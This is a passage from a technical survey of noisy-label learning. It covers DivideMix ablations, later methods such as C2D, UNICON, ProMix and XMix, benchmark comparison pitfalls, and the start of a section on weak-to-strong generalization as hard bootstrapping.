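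A short calculation, not in the paper, shows how strong the penalty is. Suppose the network can set the probabilities for one picture freely. Minimising ordinary cross-entropy would push the probability of the given label towards 1 and the loss towards 0. With ten classes, the penalised loss is lowest when that probability is only 0.48, where the cross-entropy is 0.74, so even a fully memorised label keeps a sizeable loss.

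On CIFAR-10, the penalty spread the losses enough for the mixture model to separate correct labels from wrong ones. After ten further epochs of DivideMix, the losses on correct labels had fallen sharply, while most losses on wrong labels stayed high. By then sharpening had replaced the penalty, so the later stage of training favours confident predictions, as bootstrapping does.

### The contribution of each part

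Li, Socher and Hoi removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the best accuracy in four of their settings.

| Version | CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | CIFAR-10, symmetric 90% | CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.6% | 76.0% | 93.4% | 31.5% |
| One of the two networks at test time | 94.2% | 75.5% | 92.7% | 29.9% |
| Only one network in training | 94.0% | 74.3% | 91.9% | 27.7% |
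| No label refinement | 94.6% | 73.7% | 87.7% | 26.9% |
| No averaging over random copies | 94.1% | 73.9% | 89.5% | 26.9% |
| One network, original MixMatch | 92.8% | 70.1% | 86.5% | 25.0% |

Label refinement matters most under asymmetric noise, where removing it lowers accuracy by 5.7 points. On CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% symmetric noise, removing it changes accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A likely reason is that under asymmetric noise, many wrong labels are treated as clean when the data is divided. Among the deer images, 60% are labeled correctly and 40% are labeled "horse", so reducing the weight of the wrong labels even slightly can help the correct ones outweigh them.

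On CIFAR-100 at 90% noise, training two networks scores 3.8 points higher than training one, but part of that gain comes from averaging two predictions at test time, which would help any pair of networks. Comparing the second and third rows removes the effect of averaging and leaves a gain of 2.2 points. Across all nine settings in the paper, the same comparison shows gains of 0.2 to 2.2 points. Li, Socher and Hoi present the exchange between networks as their protection against confirmation bias, but its measured effect is small.

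### Tuning and training time

Li, Socher and Hoi used a small validation set to choose λ_u, the weight of the squared error on examples whose labels were dropped, for each CIFAR experiment. They did not tune any other setting separately for each experiment.

| Dataset | Noise | λ_u |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Symmetric 20%, asymmetric 40% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Symmetric 50% and 80% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Symmetric 90% | 50 |
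| CIFAR-100 | Symmetric 20% | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Symmetric 50% to 90% | 150 |

DivideMix also sets λ_u, the weight of the separate loss on pictures with dropped labels, to zero on Clothing1M and on WebVision, a collection of pictures from web searches. These pictures still influence training as mixing partners and through the prior term. In the two CIFAR-10 settings with λ_u = 0, they make up about 18% of the average blend in the group that keeps its labels, because half of the partners come from the dropped group and a partner's average share is 36%. On the datasets with real label errors, DivideMix therefore relies much less on semi-supervised learning than its description suggests.

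Both λ_u and the threshold for keeping a label depend on the noise rate, and Li, Socher and Hoi raised the threshold to 0.6 at 90% noise. Choosing them therefore requires a rough idea of the noise rate or a validation set. Reusing a published λ_u also requires checking how the code computes the squared error. MixMatch divides the error by the number of classes, but DivideMix's published formula omits this step, which changes the effective weight by a factor of 100 on CIFAR-100.

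Training DivideMix on CIFAR-10 took 5.2 hours on one V100 graphics card, compared with 4.3 hours for co-teaching+ and 6.0 for PENCIL. In each epoch, dividing the data took 17.2 seconds, preparing the targets and blends took 16.0, and the training steps took 12.5. ELR+ took 2.3 hours on the same type of card.

Horváth and colleagues compared DivideMix with their own method, which changes only how often each example is used in training. Their method favours examples on which several briefly trained networks disagree, because a wrong label usually has a high loss under all of them. DivideMix matched the method's accuracy but took 4.8 times as long.

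### How many of the kept labels are correct

In *XMix*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well DivideMix separates correct from incorrect labels in CIFAR-10 under symmetric noise. In the table, precision is the share of kept labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that DivideMix keeps. The second column follows from their definition of the noise.

| Labels replaced at random | Correct before division | Precision | Recall | Test accuracy |
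|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 99.3% | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| 50% | 55% | 94.9% | 85.3% | 94.6% |
| 80% | 28% | 80.3% | 52.7% | 93.2% |
| 90% | 19% | 38.6% | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| 95% | 14.5% | 21.5% | 72.5% | 51.3% |
| 98% | 11.8% | 17.3% | 31.4% | 17.2% |

When noise rises from 80% to 90%, DivideMix's accuracy falls by 17 points, although it keeps about the same number of correct labels (roughly 7,400 and 7,300 out of 50,000 images). The number of wrong labels it keeps rises from about 1,800 to 11,600, so at 90% noise most of the labels the semi-supervised stage starts from are wrong. At 80% noise, that stage makes up for the loss of nearly half the correct labels, as the MixMatch results would suggest.

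### Pre-training without labels

Many later methods keep the structure of DivideMix and fix one part of it. In *Contrast to Divide*, Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2021) focused on the warm-up, which leaves the network with poor features if it is too short and lets it memorise wrong labels if it is too long. On CIFAR-100, they measured how well the losses separated correct labels from wrong ones and how useful the features were. Both measures peaked at about the same epoch and then declined, but finding that epoch requires clean labels, and even the peak was low when the noise was heavy.

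The C2D method trains the features before the network sees any label, so label noise cannot affect this stage. It uses SimCLR, a self-supervised method that teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair. After this training, a warm-up of five epochs was enough at every noise level.

On CIFAR-100 with 90% symmetric noise, C2D raised DivideMix's best accuracy from 31.5% to 58.7%. Most of the improvement came from C2D's self-supervised pre-training, since the same pre-training followed by ordinary training with mixup reached 55.5%, though with a larger network. DivideMix added more at 50% noise, where C2D reached 76.4% and pre-training followed by mixup reached 69.1%. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) similarly found that self-supervised pre-training on the noisy dataset improves accuracy and the detection of wrong labels without any special method for noise.

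Pre-training helped little with consistent errors, because better features do not indicate which of two similar classes is the correct label. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, C2D's best accuracy was the same as DivideMix's, and its final accuracy was lower, at 90.8% compared with 92.1%.

C2D also lowered the threshold for keeping a label from 0.5 to 0.03, which lets refinement override a kept label, as it never could at 0.5. If c is 0.1 for the deer labelled "horse", the program now keeps the label but gives it only a tenth of the weight in the refined label. With network A's predictions, the sharpened target is then 0.82 for deer.

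The pre-training took 1,000 epochs on four graphics cards. Starting both networks from the same features also makes them more alike, but DivideMix relies on them making different mistakes. *Friends and Foes in Learning from Noisy Labels* (2021) therefore argues for using two different self-supervised networks as starting points.

### Weak and strong augmentation

*Augmentation Strategies for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Nishi, Ding and colleagues, 2021) changed only how the program alters the pictures. Weak augmentation crops and flips a picture at random. Strong augmentation also rotates, shears or inverts it, which usually helps a network to generalise but makes the loss a less reliable guide to the label. The method therefore used weakly altered copies to measure losses and guess labels, and strongly altered copies for the training step.

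This raised DivideMix's best accuracy from 76.0% to 91.9% on CIFAR-10 with 90% symmetric noise, and from 31.5% to 41.2% on CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate. The extra copies require additional passes through the network.

The warm-up had to use weak augmentation when the noise was heavy. With strong augmentation from the first epoch, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90% noise peaked at 35.3% and ended at 10.0%, which is chance level. Nishi and colleagues found that strong augmentation raised the losses on correct labels and lowered those on wrong ones, leaving little difference between them for the mixture model to use. At 20% noise, the type of augmentation made no difference, and on Clothing1M the strong warm-up was slightly better, at 75.1% compared with 74.7%.

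Results at 90% noise may also vary a lot between runs. When Nishi and colleagues used two separate sets of weakly altered copies, one for the losses and one for training, accuracy fell to 36.1%. The drop is surprisingly large for such a small change, and they do not report how much repeated runs differed.

### Other ways of dividing the dataset

Some successors to DivideMix divide each class separately, much as Gui and colleagues select examples within each class. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), a paper on radar images, shows that the distribution of losses differs between classes and fits a separate mixture to each class.

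UNICON, a 2022 successor to DivideMix, replaces the mixture with a fixed measure and a cutoff. As *LNL+K* (2023) describes it, the program keeps a label if the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the label and the prediction is below the cutoff. This divergence always lies between 0 and 1, so no extreme value can distort the division. The deer labelled "horse" has a divergence of 0.61 under network A and 0.44 under network B. For a one-hot label, however, the divergence depends only on the probability of the labelled class, and ranking by divergence gives the same order as ranking by loss. UNICON's advantage can therefore come only from the choice of cutoff.

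ProMix instead enlarges the kept set. After selecting pictures by loss, it also keeps those for which the network confidently predicts the given label. *HamBR* (2026) points out that these methods share a weakness. A mislabeled picture can lie near the boundary between two classes, or its wrong label can match a confident mistake by the network, and its loss then looks like that of a correctly labeled picture.

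XMix adds a signal that does not depend on the given labels. It takes features from DINOv2, a self-supervised network pre-trained on a large external collection of images, and uses them to find the ten nearest neighbours of each picture. It divides the pictures by loss, with a separate mixture for each class, and then adds to the kept set every neighbour of a kept picture that has the same given label as that picture. For the class with the fewest kept pictures, it searches twenty neighbours instead of ten. XMix also estimates dropped labels from the predictions for neighbouring pictures.

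The neighbours' labels can also be used to estimate the noise rate. If 50% of the labels in ten classes are random, 55% are correct, and two pictures of the same class have the same label with a probability of 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325. Inverting this relation gives the noise rate from the measured agreement. Li, Lu and colleagues calibrate the relation on CIFAR-10 and describe the result as a coarse estimate, good enough to choose between settings for low, moderate, high and extreme noise.

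When Li, Lu and colleagues applied their selection and guessing to DivideMix, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90% noise rose from 76.0% to 91.2%. Recall rose from 77.0% to 99.2% while precision fell from 38.6% to 25.6%, and they conclude that recall matters more than precision under heavy noise. Low precision is expected at this noise rate, because two pictures of the same class share the correct label 3.6% of the time and the same wrong label 7.3% of the time. The type of error may also matter, since wrong labels with a low loss tend to match the network's own mistakes, while those added through neighbours are closer to random and more likely to cancel out.

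The table compares best accuracies. The figures for UNICON, ProMix and XMix come from Li, Lu and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, symmetric 90% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 90% | CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 76.0% | 31.5% | 93.4% |
| Weak and strong augmentation | 91.9% | 41.2% | 94.6% |
| C2D | 93.6% | 58.7% | 93.5% |
| UNICON | 90.8% | 44.8% | 94.1% |
| ProMix | 93.4% | 42.9% | 96.6% |
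| XMix with ProMix | 95.9% | 68.0% | 96.6% |

The large gains are all at 90% symmetric noise, far above the noise rate of any real dataset. XMix also benefits from the external images used to train DINOv2. With SimCLR features instead, its DivideMix version scored 87.2% rather than 91.2% in the first column.

Small differences in reported accuracy under asymmetric noise are not reliable. Li, Lu and colleagues list DivideMix at 91.7% in the last column, but the original paper reports 93.4%. On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, they list it at 55.1%, while Zheltonozhskii and colleagues obtained 72.2% using the published code.

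### Pictures that belong to none of the classes

DivideMix assumes that every picture with a dropped label belongs to one of the dataset's classes. This is true of CIFAR-10 but often not of pictures from the web. If a search for "deer" returns a photograph of a John Deere tractor, DivideMix will probably drop the label, but it will then predict another class and train on that prediction. Sharpening makes this worse by making an uncertain prediction more confident.

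*Manifold DivideMix* (2023) uses self-supervised features to find pictures that belong to none of the listed classes early in training, since they tend to lie away from the clusters formed by the real classes. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) divides the dataset into three groups instead of two, with thresholds that adapt to each class. Correctly labelled pictures keep their labels. The network learns from a set of candidate labels when a picture of a listed class is mislabelled, and learns only which classes to rule out when a picture belongs to no listed class.

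Mixing can also spread errors, because a wrong label affects every blend that includes its picture. *SelectMix* (2025) therefore compares each given label with the network's prediction and chooses mixing partners based on whether they match. For the tractor labelled "deer", the label and prediction will usually differ, so the program can avoid blending its label into pictures of real deer.

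## Comparing the methods on noisy benchmarks

The accuracies in the previous sections come from papers with different networks, training lengths and types of noise. With 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, ordinary cross-entropy finished at 76.3% in Han and colleagues' experiments and at 81.8% in Arazo and colleagues' experiments. This 5.5-point gap for the same baseline is as large as many of the gains claimed for new methods.

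### The benchmark datasets

Most experimenters take CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, assume that the original labels are correct, and corrupt a share of them. This lets them set the noise rate and count how many wrong labels a method finds. The other common datasets contain naturally occurring label errors. Most of the details below come from Li and Zhu.

| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Source of the labels | Share wrong |
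|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 50,000 each | 10 and 100 | Curated, then corrupted | Set by the experimenter |
| CIFAR-10N | 50,000 | 10 | Paid workers | 9% to 40% |
| CIFAR-100N | 50,000 | 100 | Paid workers | 40% |
| ANIMAL-10N | 50,000 | 10 | Trained students | About 8% |
| Food-101N | 310,009 | 101 | Web searches | About 18% |
| Clothing1M | 1,000,000 | 14 | Text on shopping sites | About 38% |
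| WebVision | 2.4 million | 1,000 | Web searches | About 20% |

Clothing1M contains pictures whose surrounding text included exactly one of 14 keywords, with that keyword used as the label. It also contains about 72,000 other pictures with labels checked by people, including 14,313 for validation and 10,526 for testing.

WebVision has the same 1,000 categories as ImageNet. Researchers usually train on a subset, often called mini-WebVision, that contains the Google images for the first 50 classes, about 66,000 images according to *Beyond Loss Values* (2026). They test on the validation images of both WebVision and ImageNet.

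*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* introduced the CIFAR-N datasets because earlier real-world collections take a lot of compute to train on and nobody knows the true labels of their training pictures. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 picture, and their answers yield several training sets. "Aggregate" takes the majority vote and has 9% wrong labels. "Random 1" uses one answer per picture and has 17%. "Worst" uses a wrong answer wherever any of the three workers gave one, and has 40%.

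### The state of 2020

Li, Socher and Hoi compared DivideMix with most of the methods covered so far. The table gives their figures, with best and last accuracy for CIFAR-10. A dash means they did not report a result.

| Method | CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 62.9 / 26.1 | 85.0 / 72.3 | 69.2% |
| Fixed-weight bootstrapping | 63.3 / 26.8 | – | – |
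| Transition matrix (Patrini and colleagues) | 63.3 / 26.2 | 87.2 / 83.1 | 69.8% |
| Co-teaching+ | 67.4 / 45.5 | – | – |
| Mixup | 71.6 / 46.7 | – | – |
| PENCIL | 77.5 / 76.5 | 88.5 / 88.1 | 73.5% |
| Joint optimisation (Tanaka and colleagues) | – | 88.9 / 88.4 | 72.2% |
| Dynamic bootstrapping with mixup (Arazo and colleagues) | 86.8 / 86.6 | 87.4 / 86.3 | 71.0% |
| DivideMix | 93.2 / 92.9 | 93.4 / 92.1 | 74.8% |

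At 80% noise, every method that sets weights per example, rewrites labels or divides the dataset far outperforms a fixed blend of labels and predictions. The ranking of these methods changes with the type of noise. Arazo and colleagues' method beats PENCIL by ten points under symmetric noise but loses to it by about two under asymmetric noise and on Clothing1M.

Some of the gaps depend on how Li, Socher and Hoi obtained the competitors' figures. They reran all the methods in the asymmetric column, and joint optimisation finished at 88.4%. Tanaka and colleagues, who proposed joint optimisation, had reported 91.7% for the same noise with a different network. DivideMix's lead at the end of training is 3.7 points over the rerun but only 0.4 over the reported figure. Joint optimisation needs a learning rate suited to the noise, which may explain the weaker rerun.

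The comparison also gives the method of Arazo and colleagues an advantage. Li, Socher and Hoi list results for its simpler version at 80% noise and its modified version at 90%, and choosing between the versions this way requires knowing the noise rate.

### Why the methods differ less on real errors

DivideMix finishes 67 points above cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, but only 5.5 points above it on Clothing1M. More than half of the larger gap is accuracy that cross-entropy reached at its peak and then lost by memorising noisy labels. On CIFAR-10 the network trains on each picture about 300 times. On Clothing1M, Li, Socher and Hoi started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and drew 1,000 batches of 32 labelled pictures in each of 80 epochs. That is 2.56 million draws from a set of a million pictures, or fewer than three per picture on average. With so few repeats, there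 is less late memorisation to prevent.

Clothing1M also has fewer wrong labels, about 38% compared with 72%. They are harder to detect from their loss because many are consistent confusions between similar garments.

It is also unknown how much methods can still improve on Clothing1M. Part of the remaining 25% error may come from classes that people cannot reliably tell apart, since the list contains both "knitwear" and "sweater". On CIFAR-10, training on the true labels gives an upper limit on accuracy.

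Clothing1M has 10,526 test images, so an accuracy near 75% has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way from the choice of images alone. Two methods half a point apart are therefore hard to rank, and a small lead can easily come from a lucky run.

Mini-WebVision looks like an exception, as DivideMix scored 77.3% on WebVision's validation images, 12 points above the next method. However, Li, Socher and Hoi copied the other figures from an earlier paper and gave none for cross-entropy, so their table doesn't show how much the noise handling contributed. The earlier baselines were probably weak, since seven of the eight WebVision validation results in *ε-Softmax* (2025), which presents a modified softmax function, exceed the 65.2% of DivideMix's closest competitor. The highest is 71.3%.

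### Best accuracy on clean test data

Best accuracy depends on the test labels, because the experimenter uses them to choose the epoch. A practitioner with only noisy labels may choose a different one. Last accuracy avoids this problem but exaggerates the advantage of any method that prevents memorisation, since a sensible user of cross-entropy would have stopped training earlier. At 80% symmetric noise, DivideMix gains 30 points over cross-entropy in best accuracy and 67 in last accuracy. Its gain over cross-entropy stopped early using noisy validation labels should be closer to 30 points.

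The choice is not settled even within a single paper. *ε-Softmax* gives best accuracy for CIFAR-N and last accuracy for WebVision and Clothing1M. The effect may also explain why published results for plain cross-entropy disagree so much on the same human labels:

| Training labels | *ε-Softmax*, best epoch | *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions* |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, Aggregate | 87.8% | 85.1% |
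| CIFAR-10N, Random 1 | 85.0% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, Worst | 77.7% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100N | 55.5% | 49.7% |

The right-hand column comes from *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), which used a smaller, eight-layer network on CIFAR-10N. A smaller network alone would probably lower all three CIFAR-10N figures by similar amounts, but the gap between the columns grows from 3 to 16 points as the labels get worse. Measuring accuracy after the network has memorised the wrong labels would produce that pattern. On CIFAR-100N, both columns come from a 34-layer ResNet, and they still differ by six points.

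### Two meanings of 80% noise

In the table for 2020, 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels were replaced with randomly drawn classes. The draw could return the true class, so 72% of the labels were wrong. Li, Socher and Hoi also tested DivideMix with the true class excluded from the draw.

| Dataset and convention | Labels actually wrong | DivideMix accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 80%, true class included | 72% | 93.2% |
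| CIFAR-10, 80%, true class excluded | 80% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 90%, true class included | 81% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 80%, true class included | 79.2% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 80%, true class excluded | 80% | 60.0% |

Whether a randomly drawn noisy label can be the true one changes the CIFAR-10 result by 13 points, more than the gain reported for most new methods. It makes little difference on CIFAR-100, because a label drawn at random from 100 classes is rarely the true one.

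The written definitions are not always reliable. Cordeiro and Carneiro, as well as Li and Zhu, give τ/(c − 1) as the probability of each label under either convention, but it should be τ/c when the draw includes the true class. Li, Lu and colleagues describe symmetric noise as a flip to any other class, but their formula for the noise rate allows the true class to be drawn. The safest check is to look at the code and count the wrong labels.

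### Extra networks, mixup and pre-training

DivideMix averages the predictions of two networks at test time, while most of its competitors in 2020 used one. Averaging raises accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.6 to 2.1 points on CIFAR-100. On Clothing1M, where Li, Socher and Hoi report no single-network result, DivideMix leads PENCIL by 1.3 points. Averaging two PENCIL networks might have closed much of that gap.

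At low noise, mixup alone can account for most of DivideMix's gain over cross-entropy. With 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy was 86.8% for cross-entropy, 95.6% for mixup and 96.1% for DivideMix, which also finds and replaces wrong labels. DivideMix's lead over mixup was therefore half a point by best accuracy, though it was 3.4 points at the end of training. At 80% noise, the lead was over 20 points by either measure. Someone with lightly corrupted labels would get most of the benefit by using mixup and stopping training at a sensible point.

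Pre-training raises the same problem when only the new method starts from better features. Starting from ImageNet weights is standard on Clothing1M, and it doesn't distort comparisons there as long as every method does it. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues controlled for pre-training by also running ordinary training with mixup from their self-supervised features, which showed that DivideMix added little at 90% noise.

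### Clean labels used for tuning

Li, Socher and Hoi used a small validation set to choose the weight of one loss term in each CIFAR experiment, and Han and colleagues gave co-teaching the true noise rate. Other methods train on verified labels directly. The method in *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026), for instance, learns from the validation sets of Clothing1M and Food-101N, so its accuracy on Clothing1M is not comparable with that of a method trained only on noisy labels.

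A useful test is how well a model can do with the clean labels alone. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) reports that meta-learning methods usually use 1,000 clean images on CIFAR-10. Berthelot and colleagues' MixMatch, which treated all the other images as unlabelled, reached 88.9% with 250 correct labels and 93.8% with 4,000, so it should score between those figures with 1,000. L2B, which used 1,000 clean images as well as the noisy dataset, scored 91.8% with 40% asymmetric noise. The networks differ, but the noisy labels may have contributed very little to L2B's score.

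Clean labels may not be necessary for tuning. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* also reports that a noisy validation set guided label correction on CIFAR-10 better than the usual 1,000 clean images and about as well as 1,500 to 3,000. Herde, Lührs and Huseljic (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, studied labels from several crowd workers and found that criteria based only on noisy validation labels could pick good settings. They call tuning on true labels "often unrealistic" and also criticise the common alternative of leaving every method at its default settings.

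Uneven tuning can determine which of two similar methods scores higher. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that papers on finding wrong labels typically compare a new method with one or two others, with different amounts of tuning. A claimed gain is more convincing when the researchers used the same hyperparameter search for every method, or when someone other than the method's inventor ran the comparison.

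### Injected noise in 2026

The newest broad comparison on CIFAR comes from Li, Lu and colleagues. Their DivideMix figures for symmetric noise are identical to those in the original 2020 paper, so they apparently copied at least these.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 50% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 96.1% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 77.3% | 74.6% | 60.2% |
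| UNICON | 96.0% | 95.6% | 93.9% | 78.9% | 77.6% | 63.9% |
| L2B | 96.7% | 95.6% | 94.8% | 80.1% | 78.1% | 69.6% |
| ProMix | 97.7% | 97.4% | 95.5% | 82.6% | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| XMix with ProMix | 97.8% | 97.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% | 80.3% | 75.2% |

On CIFAR-10, methods developed over six years have improved on DivideMix by between two and three points at these noise rates. The gains are larger on CIFAR-100, particularly at 80% noise. XMix also uses features from DINOv2, but it improves on ProMix by at most 0.2 points at 20% and 50% noise, so knowing which images resemble each other seems to help only when correct labels are scarce.

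The CIFAR-100 figures in the L2B row above probably come from a version that adds L2B to a semi-supervised method such as DivideMix. For L2B by itself, Zhou and colleagues reported 71.8% at 20% noise and 64.5% at 50% noise, which are 8 and 14 points lower.

Researchers now also compare methods at noise rates above 90%. When the share of randomly replaced labels rises from 90% to 92%, DivideMix's accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 76.0% to 57.6%, while XMix with ProMix still reaches 93.9%. At 98% noise, 11.8% of the labels in each class are correct and each of the other nine classes accounts for 9.8%, and XMix's accuracy falls to 56.5%. These are good tests of how little information a method can work with, but the noisiest real dataset in the list above has about 40% wrong labels.

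### Human and instance-dependent errors

CIFAR-N is a more relevant test because its label errors are human. The cross-entropy and co-teaching+ figures below are the best accuracies listed in *ε-Softmax*. The others come from *Label Noise*, by Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), who took the DivideMix and ProMix figures from a public leaderboard and added their own method in the last row.

| Method | Aggregate (9% wrong) | Random 1 (17%) | Worst (40%) | CIFAR-100N (40%) |
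|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.8% | 85.0% | 77.7% | 55.5% |
| Co-teaching+ | 90.6% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 57.9% |
| DivideMix | 95.0% | 95.2% | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| ProMix | 97.7% | 97.4% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 features | 98.7% | 98.8% | 95.7% | 83.2% |

DivideMix still gains 15 points over cross-entropy on the "Worst" labels, the same as on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, which makes 45% of labels wrong. On CIFAR-100N the gain is 16 points, compared with 28 on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise. With 100 classes, people have many more similar pairs to confuse, and consistent confusions are the errors DivideMix handles least well. The human noise rate is also somewhat lower, which leaves less to gain.

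Methods that only change the loss still perform worse than DivideMix. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) compares nine losses and loss corrections on CIFAR-100N, and the best of them reaches 62.2%, nine points below DivideMix. Part of that difference comes from DivideMix's mixup and second network.

Simulated instance-dependent noise lowers accuracy more than human label noise at a similar rate. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, an eight-layer network trained with cross-entropy scored 74.8% on CIFAR-10 with 20% simulated noise, 57.9% with 40% and 37.2% with 60%. It scored 61.8% with the human "Worst" labels, about 40% of which are wrong.

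How the noise is simulated also matters. Li and Zhu describe a method that estimates how often annotators confuse particular parts of an object and combines the estimates for each picture. Another method trains networks on the clean dataset and uses their wrong predictions as labels. Li and Zhu object that these labels reflect the mistakes of networks rather than people.

### Ignoring the noise on top of pretrained features

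The last row of the CIFAR-N table shows a classifier trained without any method for label noise. Zhu and colleagues passed the pictures through DINOv2, left its parameters unchanged, and fitted logistic regression to the resulting features as if every label were correct. They chose the regression settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels and did not alter the pictures. The classifier beat every leaderboard method on all the CIFAR-N label sets except "Worst".

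They support the approach with a theory of when noisy labels are informative. For a picture x, let η_j be the true probability of class j and η̃_j the probability that an annotator gives it the label j. Their relative signal strength is

M(x) = the minimum over j of (max η̃ − η̃_j) / (max η − η_j).

Classes for which both differences are zero do not count. Suppose a picture certainly shows a deer, and annotators would call it "deer" 60% of the time, "horse" 30% and "dog" 10%. Then M = (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.3. If "horse" were the most common label, M would be 0.

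Now let M exceed some value κ for all but a share ε of the pictures. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with n noisy examples and K classes, no learning rule can guarantee an error closer to the best possible than

(K − 1)/K × ε + a term proportional to (1/κ) × √(1/n).

Choosing the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the noisy labels guarantees

ε + a term of order (1/κ) × √(V/n),

leaving out logarithmic factors. V measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, and the proof assumes that the family contains the best predictor of the noisy labels. With ten classes the leading terms are 0.9ε and ε, so ignoring the noise is nearly optimal in the worst case. The condition for losing nothing is a familiar one. When every picture has a definite class, the true class must be the most common label for each picture.

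This is consistent with the gains of DivideMix. A deep network trained from random parameters is so flexible that its V term is enormous, which makes the guarantee useless for 50,000 pictures. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training of a whole network does much worse than specialised methods. A linear classifier on fixed features has a small V and cannot easily memorise individual labels, and the features do not depend on the labels.

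The comparison in the table is nevertheless unequal, because DINOv2 was pretrained on a large external image collection. Much of the nine-point lead on CIFAR-100N must come from those pretrained features. The accuracy each method loses between the "Aggregate" and "Worst" labels better indicates its robustness to label errors. The loss is 10.1 points for cross-entropy, 3.0 for the linear classifier, 2.5 for DivideMix and 1.3 for ProMix. Correcting labels therefore still helps when the noise is heavy, even compared with a strong pretrained baseline.

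Zhu and colleagues estimate that the "Worst" labels carry no useful signal for at most 4% of pictures, which is close to the linear classifier's error of 4.3%. ProMix has a lower error, 3.7%. The lower bound applies to the hardest problem of its kind, so a method can beat it on a particular dataset by exploiting regularities that the theory does not assume, such as the tendency of similar pictures to share a class.

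If a good pretrained network is available, the linear classifier is a sensible first step. It takes little compute to train and provides a baseline that a more elaborate method should have to beat using the same features.

### From pictures to text

The benchmarks above all use images, and Li, Socher and Hoi left adapting DivideMix to language for future work. Blending the label with the prediction, fitting a mixture to the losses and selecting examples by small loss need no adaptation, because they require only a label and a list of class probabilities, which are also available in text classification.

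The components that contributed most at high noise are harder to transfer to text. Cropping or flipping a picture leaves its class unchanged, but deleting a word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Mixup can't blend sentences pixel by pixel as it does images, so it would have to combine the network's internal features instead.

Text classifiers usually start from a pretrained language model, so the results with DINOv2 are the closest parallel. They suggest that self-correction would help a text classifier less than it helps a network trained from scratch, particularly when few labels are wrong. However, the linear classifier was less prone to memorising wrong labels because its features were fixed. Fine-tuning changes the language model's parameters, so the model can fit wrong labels much more easily, and the older methods may then help more.

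## The weak-to-strong confidence loss as hard bootstrapping

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned large language models on labels produced by much smaller ones. To let the large model's predictions differ from these labels, they added a term called an auxiliary confidence loss. The resulting loss can be written as a single cross-entropy, which is Reed and colleagues' hard bootstrapping loss with a larger weight on the prediction and a different rule for rounding it to 0 or 1.

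Developers currently train AI assistants partly on human judgements of their output. Future models may produce work that people cannot judge reliably, such as a million lines of complicated code. Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise such models, so Burns and colleagues, working on AI alignment at OpenAI, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the future model.

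### A small model as the annotator

For each text dataset, the experiment has four steps:

1. Split the training data in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on the true labels of the first half.
2. Run the supervisor on the second half and store its predicted probabilities as weak labels.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels.
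4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

All the models were versions of GPT-4 of different sizes, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Burns and colleagues also studied chess puzzles and the prediction of human preferences between chatbot answers, but they developed the confidence loss for 22 text classification datasets. They turned each dataset into a yes-or-no task. For instance, they split each multiple-choice question into several examples, each of which pairs the question with one candidate answer and is labeled 1 if that answer is correct. They also balanced the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.

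A weak label is a given label, as this report uses the term. If the supervisor is right on 65% of the examples, its labels favour the wrong class on the other 35%. These errors are instance-dependent because they occur on questions that are hard for a small model. Burns and colleagues consider them much harder to deal with than uniform noise, and Tanaka and colleagues' method failed on similar errors.

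The student can also learn the supervisor's consistent errors, which carry over to new examples, rather than just memorising individual labels. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would copy the supervisor, including its errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often began to fall before it had seen all the training data once, so it must have been learning such consistent errors.

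### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

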